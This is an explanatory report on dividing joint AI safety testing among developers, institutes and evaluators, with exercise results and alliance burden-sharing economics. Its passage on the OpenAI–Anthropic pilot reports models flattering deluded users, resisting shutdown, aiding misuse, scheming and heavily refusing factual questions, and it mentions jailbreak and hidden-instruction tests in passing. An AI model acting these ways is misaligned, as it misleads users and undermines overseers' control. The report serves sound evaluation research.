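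After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but no details had followed, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

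The United States and China can compare methods without testing jointly, and neither has announced plans to run the same test as the other or share its scores. The incident channel would carry warnings about things that have already gone wrong, and it is unfinished. Just before the summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. He suggested that technical staff at existing safety institutions could run the channel. If they did, it might bring American and Chinese testers into regular contact, which would make joint tests easier to arrange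 later.

### An example with three members

Suppose three fictional companies agree to test a new model together. Alder, an American developer, built the model and runs it on servers in the United States. Brume is a French developer, and Selat is an outside evaluator in Singapore. The table shows one cautious arrangement, though a real group would need legal advice in each country.

| Test | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | Who sees the results |
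|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Approved biologists at Alder; only cleared people for any secret part | The same people | Brume and Selat get the overall verdict and the numbers of questions and attempts |
| Hacking | Named testers at all three | Alder's approved staff first; named testers at Brume and Selat after an export check | All three; makers of affected software hear of new flaws first |
| Language | All three | All three, except dangerous answers | All three, then the public |

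The biology test assesses whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Alder writes the questions with advice from US officials. A good answer might contain technology that export law controls, so Alder keeps the answers on its own servers and checks whether its foreign staff need a licence to read them. If Brume later wants its own model tested, the questions will have to be sent to that model in France, and the lawyers will have to repeat their legal review.

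Brume builds the hacking test from software flaws that are already public, so the questions can be shared across borders fairly freely. The model's answers may include working attack code, which can fall under export controls even when the questions don't. If the model breaks out of the practice network and does damage, Alder may have to report this to regulators, even if the contract requires confidentiality.

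Selat's language test checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Malay and Tamil as reliably as in English. Selat invents the conversations, so it has no customer data to protect. But if a request in Tamil produces usable advice on growing a pathogen, that answer falls under the biology rules. The group also withholds any wording that defeats a safeguard until Alder has fixed the problem.

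The biology verdict is the hardest to check because it comes from the company that built the model and wrote the questions. If the United States and France have a suitable agreement, a French official with security clearance might be able to inspect the test and vouch for it to Brume. Selat would need a similar agreement between the United States and Singapore. Without one, Selat would have to take Alder's word or pay for its own biology test.

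## Dividing the tests among the members

Legal limits on what members can send one another narrow the choice of who runs which test, but they rarely settle it. How the members divide the work determines which scores they can compare afterwards. Most of the evidence on this comes from government institutes, which have mainly tested models that anyone can download or rent. The only published case involving rival developers is the 2025 pilot between OpenAI and Anthropic.

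### Ways to split the work

The simplest way to divide the tests is by model, with each member running every test on one model. Each member then has to arrange access to only one model and learn how that one behaves. But the scores are hard to compare, because a difference between two models' scores may come from how the members ran the tests. If one member reports that its model solved 60% of the hacking tasks and another reports 50%, the first model may be better at hacking, or its tester may have allowed it more attempts.

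A split by type of risk avoids this problem. One member tests every model for biological risks and another tests every model for hacking, so the same people use the same software for all tests of a given risk. This makes good use of scarce experts, and secret knowledge can stay with the member that is allowed to hold it. However, no other member checks the specialist's results. If the biology team's software cuts off long answers, all of the team's scores may be too low, but the ranking of the models may still look sensible, so the error could go unnoticed.

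Members from several countries can also split the work by language. Fluency is one reason to do so, and Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) adds another: the same answer can be low-risk in one place and dangerous in another, because infrastructure, institutions and attackers' habits differ. However, translating a test may change its meaning. One exercise included an English prompt to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. If a model refuses the English request and accepts the Malay one, the difference in wording may be the reason.

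Members can also split the work by stage, with one designing the test, another running it and others grading the answers. This saves a lot of engineering, because only one member has to build and operate the software. All the answers also come from one set-up. But a mistake in that set-up affects everyone's results, and graders in different places may apply different standards.

Finally, several members can run the same test on the same model. This saves no work, but it is the only arrangement that shows how much a score depends on who did the testing. In practice, groups mix these methods and mainly have to decide how much testing to repeat.

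### Counting the runs

Suppose the three fictional companies from the previous section, Alder, Brume and Selat, want to test three models for four risks, and the legal limits don't apply. A run here means one member testing one model for one risk, though a real run would contain many tasks and attempts. If every member tests everything, the group needs 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 runs. If only one member covers each combination of risk and model, the group needs 4 × 3 = 12. If a second member repeats a quarter of those combinations, the group needs 12 + 3 = 15.

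The table shows one way to arrange the 15 runs. Each member does five of them, and neither developer tests its own model.

| Risk | Alder's model | Brume's model | A third company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Brume; Selat repeats | Alder | Brume |
| Hacking | Selat | Selat; Alder repeats | Brume |
| Fraud | Selat | Alder | Alder; Brume repeats |
| Jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards) | Brume | Selat | Alder |

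Every pair of members shares exactly one test here. Suppose Alder's software has a fault that lowers all of its scores. Alder's scores will then differ from both Selat's and Brume's on the tests they share, while Selat's and Brume's scores agree with each other, so the group knows whose set-up to inspect first. A group of two would see the difference but couldn't tell which member had caused it.

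Three repeats chosen at random have only a one-in-four chance of covering a mistake that affects just one of the 12 combinations, so the group should repeat the tests that matter most to a decision about release. Repeats also can't expose an error in material that everyone shares, since both testers will get the same wrong score. Because models' answers vary by chance, the members should agree in advance how large a gap between two scores counts as a disagreement.

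The plan also makes some comparisons between models less certain. Selat tests two of the models for hacking and Brume tests the third, so a difference between Selat's results and Brume's could come from the testers rather than the models. A group that cares most about ranking the models would do better to assign each risk to a single member and then add the repeat tests.

### Who did what in the institutes' network

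The international network of government institutes has run three joint exercises, which combined nearly all of the methods above. Two of its members followed up with a smaller one. The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Exercise | Who led | Who ran the tests | Who supplied language expertise or analysis |
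|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: maths, reading, 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | The same three; only the US ran the language test | Other members discussed the results |
| February 2025: safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, Japan | Singapore; Japan and Australia reran one language each | Australia (Mandarin), Canada (Cantonese, Farsi, Telugu), France, Japan, Kenya (Kiswahili), Korea, Singapore (Malay) |
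| February 2025: hacking | UK | UK | Japan and Korea translated tasks; Australia, the US, Singapore and the European Commission helped with analysis |
| July 2025: data leaks and fraud in nine languages | Singapore | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | Australia (Mandarin), Canada (Farsi, Telugu), France, Japan, Kenya (Kiswahili), Korea, Singapore (Hindi) |
| July 2025: hacking | UK | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Australia, Canada, Kenya, Korea and the EU AI Office analysed the records |
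| June 2026: data leaks | Singapore, Korea | Both, separately | Both |

A country's name in this table can stand for several organisations. For the February 2025 exercise, Australia drew on researchers from five bodies, including the national science agency's Data61 unit and the non-profit Gradient Institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is not listed as a participant in the July 2025 exercise, but it contributed a version of the CyBench hacking tasks, which its CAISI had prepared and the testers used.

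### Repeating the same test

The first exercise shows most clearly what repeating tests can reveal. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta publishes. They chose familiar public tests that the model was likely to do well on, because they wanted to learn how to test together.

One of these was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4% for the United States, 94.8% for the United Kingdom and 89.9% for Singapore. The institutes then exchanged code and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's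 text and how much text the model could write before the software cut it off. Fixing the software raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, to 96.2%, with no change to the model.

A reading test called SQuAD 2.0 produced a gap that could not be closed. It asks questions about short passages, and some of the questions have no answer in the passage, which can lead a model to invent one. The usual score, F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

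| Institute | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |

The model did better for the American team because that team had spent extra time on its instructions. None of the three teams had made a mistake. How carefully the instructions are written affects whether a score is closer to what a casual user would get or what a determined user could get. Testers looking for dangerous abilities usually want to know what a determined user could achieve, but a group has to decide this before it starts or its members will measure different things. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance for this reason.

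Singapore and Korea went further in June 2026 by deliberately building two separate set-ups. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office tasks, six written by each country's institute, in which an AI agent handled confidential information. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to everyone who attended, including an outside firm. The notes mentioned that the company was thinking of suing that firm, and the agent had to leave this out of the firm's copy.

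Both institutes gave every task to the same three models ten times. They used the same grading criteria and the same fourth model as an automatic grader. But Singapore used its own software and simulated some office tools. Korea built on Inspect, a testing program from the UK institute, and connected the agents to some live services. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did the whole task correctly and leaked nothing.

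| Tasks | Model | Singapore's set-up | Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Written by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five percentage points of each other, and both institutes found that Model B did best. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23 points, almost entirely because of differences in competence. Model B handled the data safely in all 60 runs in Singapore's set-up and in 59 of 60 in Korea's, but it did everything the task asked in 35 runs in one set-up and only 21 in the other. The two institutes would therefore have given the same answer about whether the model leaks data, but different answers about how often it finishes the job.

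The institutes also counted slightly differently. On Korea's tasks, 17 of Singapore's 180 runs hit a limit before the agent finished, and Singapore left them out of its percentages. Korea had no such runs. Baek and colleagues take the remaining gaps as evidence that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even when the testers agree on the tasks and grading.

### One member runs the tests and the others grade

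Most of the network's language work followed a less demanding plan, in which Singapore ran the tests and the other members translated the questions and graded the answers. The February 2025 exercise tested whether the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with public weights, work in ten languages. A full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks.

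Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. The figures come from a single run in each language, though earlier repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results.

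One institute produced all the answers for the main results, so differences in software can't explain the gaps between languages, but differences in grading can explain some of them. For instance, when the two models described ways to disable copyright protection, the English and French answers had similar content, but the English grader thought the answer too vague to be useful and the French grader thought it detailed enough to follow. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so graders' judgment could account for up to a fifth.

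Local law also changed what counted as a bad answer. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that one prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so complying with the prompt would not have been infringement there.

The members also wanted to know whether an AI model could take over the grading, which would save the most human labour. Their grading model disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Japan's team looked more closely at 400 answers from each of the two models. Human graders judged 111 of the 800 unacceptable, and the grading model rejected only 52 of those. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. Its rejections were therefore reliable in this sample, but its approvals were not. It often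 wrongly accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

In February the graders could see the grading model's verdict while they worked, which may have influenced them. Japan's team suggested hiding it, and in July 2025 the network kept those verdicts on a separate sheet.

The July exercise applied the same plan to agents. It had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Most came from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Testing two models produced 2,808 records of an agent at work, and someone had to read and judge each one. Translation was also harder, because the agents used simulated tools and the members had to decide which parts of the tools' code to translate. If a name changed in the task but not in the tool, the agent failed for a reason unrelated to safety.

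The agents did much worse than the chat models did in February. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives average pass rates of about 46% for Model A and 23% for Model B. The exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap is only a rough sign that safeguards are weaker when a model acts as an agent than when it chats. A low pass rate also doesn't always mean dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed the test if it didn't complete a harmless task.

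The reverse can also happen. Model B seemed safer in Farsi than in English when a harmless task contained a hidden malicious instruction. Canada's Farsi-speaking graders suspected that the model was just less able to follow the instruction, since it also failed to operate many of the Farsi tools. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as the models get better at the language. An institute without a Farsi speaker would have had only the scores, and might have concluded that Model B really was safer in Farsi.

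Even the common English score differs between the national chapters of the report. Canada's team gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and France's team gives 60%. Both figures could come from the same 89 passes, since 89 out of 156 tasks is 57.1% and 89 out of 148 is 60.1%. France's team may therefore have left out eight tasks that graders could not judge. The gap is only about three points, but some of the gaps between languages are no larger.

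### Dividing up the settings

The UK institute led the network's hacking tests and tried two divisions of labour. In February 2025 it ran everything itself, testing Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 CyBench tasks in English and Korean and on each of about 13,000 prompts from a French test set. Members in other countries then used Inspect to study the records. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says that agreeing on one program and one set of instructions at the start made the review faster than in November, when three institutes had to reconcile their methods afterwards.

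In July the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office shared the work of running the tests. They first ran the same baseline tests on two openly available models, E and F, to make sure that their set-ups matched. Each then changed different settings, such as the amount of text a model could produce, its instructions, its tools or its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. The shared baseline let the institutes relate their separate results to one another without all having to repeat every test.

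The choice of test affected the success rate far more than any of the settings did. The models solved more than half of the tasks in InterCode but only about a tenth of those in CyBench. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) added almost no successes, so members with small computing budgets could have used the lower limit without losing much. That may not hold for stronger models, which can make better use of the extra tokens.

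Sharing the baseline did not protect the institutes from faults in the tests. The instructions for one InterCode task named the file to read as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the records also found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or a lack of internet access, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Reading the records revealed these faults, whereas another institute running the same tasks would only have got the same low scores.

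The institutes also divided the analysis, and an error got into the conclusions. In the detailed chapters, Model E did worse as the temperature rose, with its average score on InterCode falling by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F changed little. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's public summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the swap. The detailed figures are more likely to be right. A tester who relied on the summary would be careful about temperature settings for the wrong model, so a group that splits up its analysis needs one person to check the conclusions against the data.

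### American and British tests before release

All of these exercises used models that were already available. The US and UK institutes have also tested models together before their release. They published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 a month later.

Here the institutes covered the same risks with different tests. Both examined hacking, biology, and the model's ability to write software and do AI research. For hacking, the American institute used the 40 public CyBench tasks. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of which it had developed privately. This gave them a wider range of tests, but they couldn't compare percentages, because a model that scored 40% on one set of tasks might score very differently on the other.

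The two institutes' scores were on different scales, so each institute also gave its tests to older models. Each could then say whether the new model did better or worse than its predecessors on that institute's tasks, and the two could compare their conclusions. If both found a clear improvement, that was stronger evidence than running one test twice.

The two institutes divided their 2025 work with OpenAI by risk. CAISI looked for ways an attacker could take control of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser on a customer's behalf, while the UK institute tried to bypass OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

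### The OpenAI–Anthropic pilot

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their pilot in early summer 2025 and published separate reports in August. Each company tested the other's models through the kind of connection paying customers use. Both relaxed some of the filters around their own models so the filters wouldn't block the tests. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Both companies have since replaced the models that were tested.

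Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It looked mainly at how they behaved in invented situations, for example whether they would flatter a deluded user, help with a crime or resist being shut down. It found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to cooperate with misuse, including requests for help with drugs and biological weapons. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes went along with users' delusions, o3 being the main exception.

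OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.
- **Jailbreaks.** They resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini did.
- **Invented facts.** They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and also made more mistakes.
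- **Scheming**, which here meant deceiving people or secretly working against them in a simulated task. The results were mixed, and Sonnet 4 and o3 were among the best performers.

The two reports' findings on misuse are compatible because they concern different models and different kinds of attack. Anthropic criticised GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for complying with harmful requests, and OpenAI found Claude weaker than o3 and o4-mini against deliberate tricks.

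Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Each knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on those models, so the tests may have suited some models more than others. The test situations were artificial, and a model may behave differently in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader had misjudged some jailbreak answers, a problem the institutes had also met in their language tests.

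In the pilot, the two companies never ran the same test on the same model, so the pilot couldn't show how much a result depended on the tester. Running even one shared test would have taken little extra work. If their results had differed, the companies would have needed to bring in a third tester, such as an outside evaluator, or review each other's records together to find out why.

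## Who carries most of the load when resources are unequal

The 15-run plan gave Alder, Brume and Selat five runs each, but those runs may require very different amounts of work. A jailbreak test might take one engineer two days, while a biology test could keep several specialists busy for weeks. The same amount of work is also harder for an evaluator with eight testers than for a developer with two hundred.

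The evidence on how unequal partners share work comes from military alliances, government institutes and outside evaluators, so it applies to competing developers only by analogy.

### Six kinds of load

| Kind of load | What the member gives | Who can usually give it most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants, fees, contractors' pay | Large developers, governments |
| Computing | Processor time for running models | Developers with their own data centres |
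| Staff time | People who run tests and read the answers | Members with large teams |
| Test design | Tasks, practice networks, grading rules | Specialists in the risk |
| Expertise | Knowledge of a language, a science or a type of crime | Local and specialist bodies |
| Exposure | A model of its own for others to search for faults | Only developers can give it |

A member can contribute most of one resource and little of another. In the government institutes' July 2025 exercise on data leaks and fraud, Singapore ran the main tests, wrote the grading guides and led the analysis, but it may not have used the most computing. Its main results took 18 passes through the test set, one for each of two models in nine languages. Korea's side experiments took 85 passes, based on the settings Seah and colleagues list (11 temperatures and six additional models, each tested five times). The comparison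 is rough because Korea's passes may not all have covered the full set, and some of its models were small and needed little computing.

Most of the human work went into the languages other than English. For each one, a member had to translate 156 tasks and the code of 132 simulated tools, then judge 312 records of an agent at work. If each record took ten minutes, the judging alone would take 52 hours. Canada did this for two languages. Kenya ran none of the main tests, but it did this work for Kiswahili and also wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools. The exercise's report names 70 contributors without listing their employers or hours, so outsiders can't work out which institute gave the most staff time.

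The hacking tests needed more computing power. The standard set-up gave each of the two models ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or about 6 billion tokens in total. Based on what Seah and colleagues found, five attempts of a million tokens each would have given nearly the same results with a fifth of the tokens.

Accounts of an exercise leave out some contributions because the work was done earlier. For example, the UK institute had already built Inspect, the testing program, and HiBayES, a statistical program that estimates how much each setting affects a score. Companies can also design tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers, published a chemistry test called DualChem through a partnership with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*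 (2026), the test should help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks.

Exposure is the hardest load to measure because one unreleased model could reveal more to a rival than four that are already on sale. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's, but OpenAI didn't necessarily take twice the risk.

### Share of the total and share of one's means

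Suppose the three fictional companies lend testers to a joint project.

| Member | Testers it employs | Testers it lends | Share of the project's testers | Share of its own testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 200 | 10 | 50% | 5% |
| Brume | 40 | 6 | 30% | 15% |
| Selat | 8 | 4 | 20% | 50% |

The number of testers a member supplies shows how much the project depends on it, and Alder supplies half of them. The share of its own testers that a member gives up is a better guide to whether it may have to leave. Selat gives up by far the largest share, half its testers, and can't take on another client while they are away.

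NATO's members have argued over a similar distinction for decades. They usually compare countries' defence spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), but E-IR, a website on international relations, calls this use of GDP questionable. Adjusting the figures for price differences between countries changes the ranking. The ratio also hides differences in wealth per person, and a poor country may find it harder than a rich one to give up the same percentage.

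What counts as a member's means is even less clear in AI testing. A developer with billions in revenue may employ only three people who can judge a biology test. Lending one of them is a trivial contribution relative to revenue, but it takes away a third of the company's biology team. A group should therefore compare each kind of load with the scarce resource it uses.

### Why the largest member tends to pay most

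Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tried to explain why the United States paid so much of the cost of NATO. Deterrence is what economists call a collective good, because it protects every ally, including those that spend little on it. An ally that buys another tank pays the full price but receives only part of the benefit, so each ally stops buying before the alliance as a whole has enough, and the ally that values defence most stops last.

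They illustrate this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Once the two countries are allies, Big Atlantis needs to buy only as much defence as it would have wanted alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

The same reasoning can apply to testing. Let *G* be the total amount of testing three members do, and suppose each unit costs 1. The largest member values the total at 10 ln *G*, the middle one at 4 ln *G* and the smallest at 2 ln *G*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before.

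Another unit of testing is worth 10/*G* to the largest member, so it keeps buying until the total, *G*, reaches 10 and that value falls to the price, 1. At that point another unit is worth 0.4 to the middle member and 0.2 to the smallest, so neither buys any. Another unit is worth 16/*G* to the three together, so the best total for the group is 16.

The table compares this starting point with a plan in which the group buys 16 units and the members pay in proportion to how much they value testing.

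| | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when each decides alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pays under the joint plan | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Gain from more testing | 4.70 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 7.52 |
| Additional cost | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Net result | +4.70 | −2.12 | −1.06 | +1.52 |

The group gains overall, but the two smaller members lose, because they were already getting ten units for nothing. The largest could pay them 3.18 to cover their losses and still be 1.52 better off. It would then bear 13.18 of the total cost of 16, or 82%, while receiving only 62.5% of the benefit. So if the others are free to refuse, the largest member's share of the cost exceeds its share of the benefit even under the plan that is best for the group.

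The result changes if the largest member can shut out those who don't pay. The smaller members would then compare the joint plan with testing alone, where the middle one would buy 4 units and the smallest 2. Under the joint plan, each pays what it would have paid alone but benefits from 16 units. That makes the middle member 5.55 better off and the smallest 4.16, so both have good reason to join.

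Olson and Zeckhauser thought that a military alliance could seldom withhold protection from a member, since an abandoned ally might fall to the enemy and strengthen it. A testing group can keep some things from outsiders, such as its test material and detailed reports, but outsiders still benefit when a developer repairs a dangerous model. If the group withholds a serious finding from a developer that hasn't paid, that developer's users remain at risk.

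The example understates how much the smaller members would do, because a country that gets free defence is in effect richer and may spend part of the gain on more defence. Olson and Zeckhauser found that this makes the burden less uneven, but not equal. They also allowed for emergencies in which countries don't cut back at all. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces joined the Allied side.

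### How well the theory fits alliances

In 1964 the United States had 60% of the combined national income of the 14 NATO members that Olson and Zeckhauser compared, and about 71% of their defence spending. Larger economies also generally spent a larger percentage of their income on defence, though there were exceptions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was statistically significant.

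Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 NATO members compared, but spent 7.7% of its income on defence, a larger share than any other member except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so much of the spending served a national aim that had little to do with NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that such private benefits reduce free riding, and that some disagreement among allies can therefore increase their contributions.

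They found the same tendency at the United Nations, where members with larger economies were more likely to pay their assessed contributions in full. Richer donors of foreign aid clearly gave a larger share of their income in one set of figures, but the link was not statistically significant in another. Zeckhauser later wrote that the theory had held up in many settings. He cited the oil producers' group OPEC, in which Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts in output to keep prices high.

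The theory also fits a case with the opposite pattern, which makes it more convincing. In 1960 the United States accounted for 74% of the allies' military budgets but paid only 37% of the cost of shared pipelines, depots and similar facilities. Each ally paid an agreed percentage of every such project, so none could leave any new project entirely to the others. But the facilities were in continental Europe and brought income to the countries that hosted them, so the payment rule probably wasn't the only cause.

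### When one weak member or one good test decides the result

The alliance model adds up members' contributions, so one unit from a small member counts as much as one from a large member. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other ways contributions can combine.

| What counts | Example in shared testing | Who matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of all contributions | Attempts at the same set of tasks | Whoever adds most |
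| The lowest contribution (weakest link) | Keeping a secret that every member holds | The least careful member |
| The highest contribution (best shot) | Building a hacking test that everyone can use | Whoever can build the best test |

A leak is the clearest weakest-link case. If three members hold a working method for bypassing a safeguard, and two protect it well, an attacker can still steal it from the third. Hirshleifer concluded that members generally underspend less on goods of this kind. They can't rely on somebody else's effort, because each member can ruin the result.

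That works best when the members are alike. Suppose the three members from the earlier example value security as they valued testing, and each has to pay for its own. The smallest stops at a level of 2, and the others gain nothing by going further. All three then spend the same amount, so the smallest bears the heaviest burden for its size. A level of 5.33 would be best for the group. The middle member would gain from moving to that level, but the smallest would lose 1.37 without help. The largest would gain 6.47, so it could easily cover that loss. In this case, a wealthy member does more for its own security by improving a partner's defences than by adding to its own.

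Free riding is worst with best-shot goods, according to Hirshleifer. If one member builds an excellent practice network, a second, inferior one adds little, so each member has a reason to wait for another to build it. The best builder may be a small specialist without the budget, in which case the other members can help most by paying the specialist. The US centre's version of CyBench was a best-shot contribution, since three other institutes used it in July 2025. Repeat tests are different because their purpose is to catch mistakes.

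Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these models on people who chose their contributions one after another. As they had predicted, people free rode least in the weakest-link version and most in the best-shot version. They also noted that people generally free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. An AI developer may be less generous than a volunteer in an experiment because of pressure from its lawyers and shareholders.

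### British and American resources

Budgets in the institutes' network do not follow national wealth. The US centre, long known as CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

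Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave a different ratio in July 2026, reporting that the UK institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. This funding ratio is compatible with the earlier one because Transformer counted half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which raised CAISI's funds for the year to about $15 million. Both funding ratios imply that the UK institute has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

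The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, so relative to national income, Britain spends roughly 50 to 60 times as much on its institute as the United States does. This is the reverse of the pattern in NATO in 1964. It doesn't quite refute Olson and Zeckhauser, because they define a "large" member as one that places a high value on the collective good, whatever the reason. But if Britain's budget is the only evidence that it values testing more, the explanation is circular. Checking the theory would require a separate measure of how much each government cares about the result.

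The centre's budget also leaves out much of what Americans spend on testing. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported that the centre's $10 million was part of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Other federal agencies contribute expertise, as the nuclear agency did for Anthropic's filter, and the leading American developers pay for tests of their own models.

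The two institutes' public results also differ. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by CAISI. However, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while it continued to test models internally. CAISI may therefore have done more than the public record shows.

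In the network's exercises, the UK led both rounds of hacking tests, as one would expect from its budget. Singapore led the language tests, despite having only about six million people. It has four official languages, so it may have wanted multilingual tests for its own use, just as Portugal wanted its army for purposes beyond NATO. Kenya had a similar reason to contribute to the tests in Kiswahili.

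These roles don't show how heavy the work was for each institute. Measuring that would take comparable budget and staff figures for the EU, Singapore, Japan and Kenya as well. Kenya might have used a larger share of its resources on its ten tasks than Britain did on months of test runs.

### Doubts about the US centre's capacity

Some planners of the Standards Authority doubt that the US centre has enough capacity, and its funding supports that doubt. The centre received $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that period, the models it tests became far more capable. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

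More money may not bring in enough testers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more at private companies. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. The government removed one director within days of his appointment in April, his successor resigned a few months later, and in November the head of the parent institute was filling in.

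The tests are also becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct booking, so testers now have to examine every step. With the same number of staff, they can examine fewer attempts.

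A new industry body could make the shortage worse by recruiting from the same small group of experts. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers to the Standards Authority included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who works with CAISI. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Hiring Barnes or Christiano full-time would take an expert from an organisation that already tests frontier models.

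### Small evaluators and large developers

Outside evaluators bring scarce skills to a test. The developer supplies the model and often the computing power, and decides how long the test can last. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, the biological-risk specialist, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release.

OpenAI agreed to five working days, but SecureBio, after reducing the scope of its work, got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Five times as many people could have done 20 days' work in four only if they could all have worked at the same time, but some steps have to wait for others because testers often choose their next questions after reading the first answers. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can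 do, said outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

Evaluators may also depend on developers for computing. METR can use some companies' products without paying for all the processing. It disclosed that this arrangement and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. METR says it takes no other payment from them or their employees. Free access is a valuable contribution because a long series of tests could cost a non-profit much of its budget, but the developer can withdraw that access after an unwelcome report.

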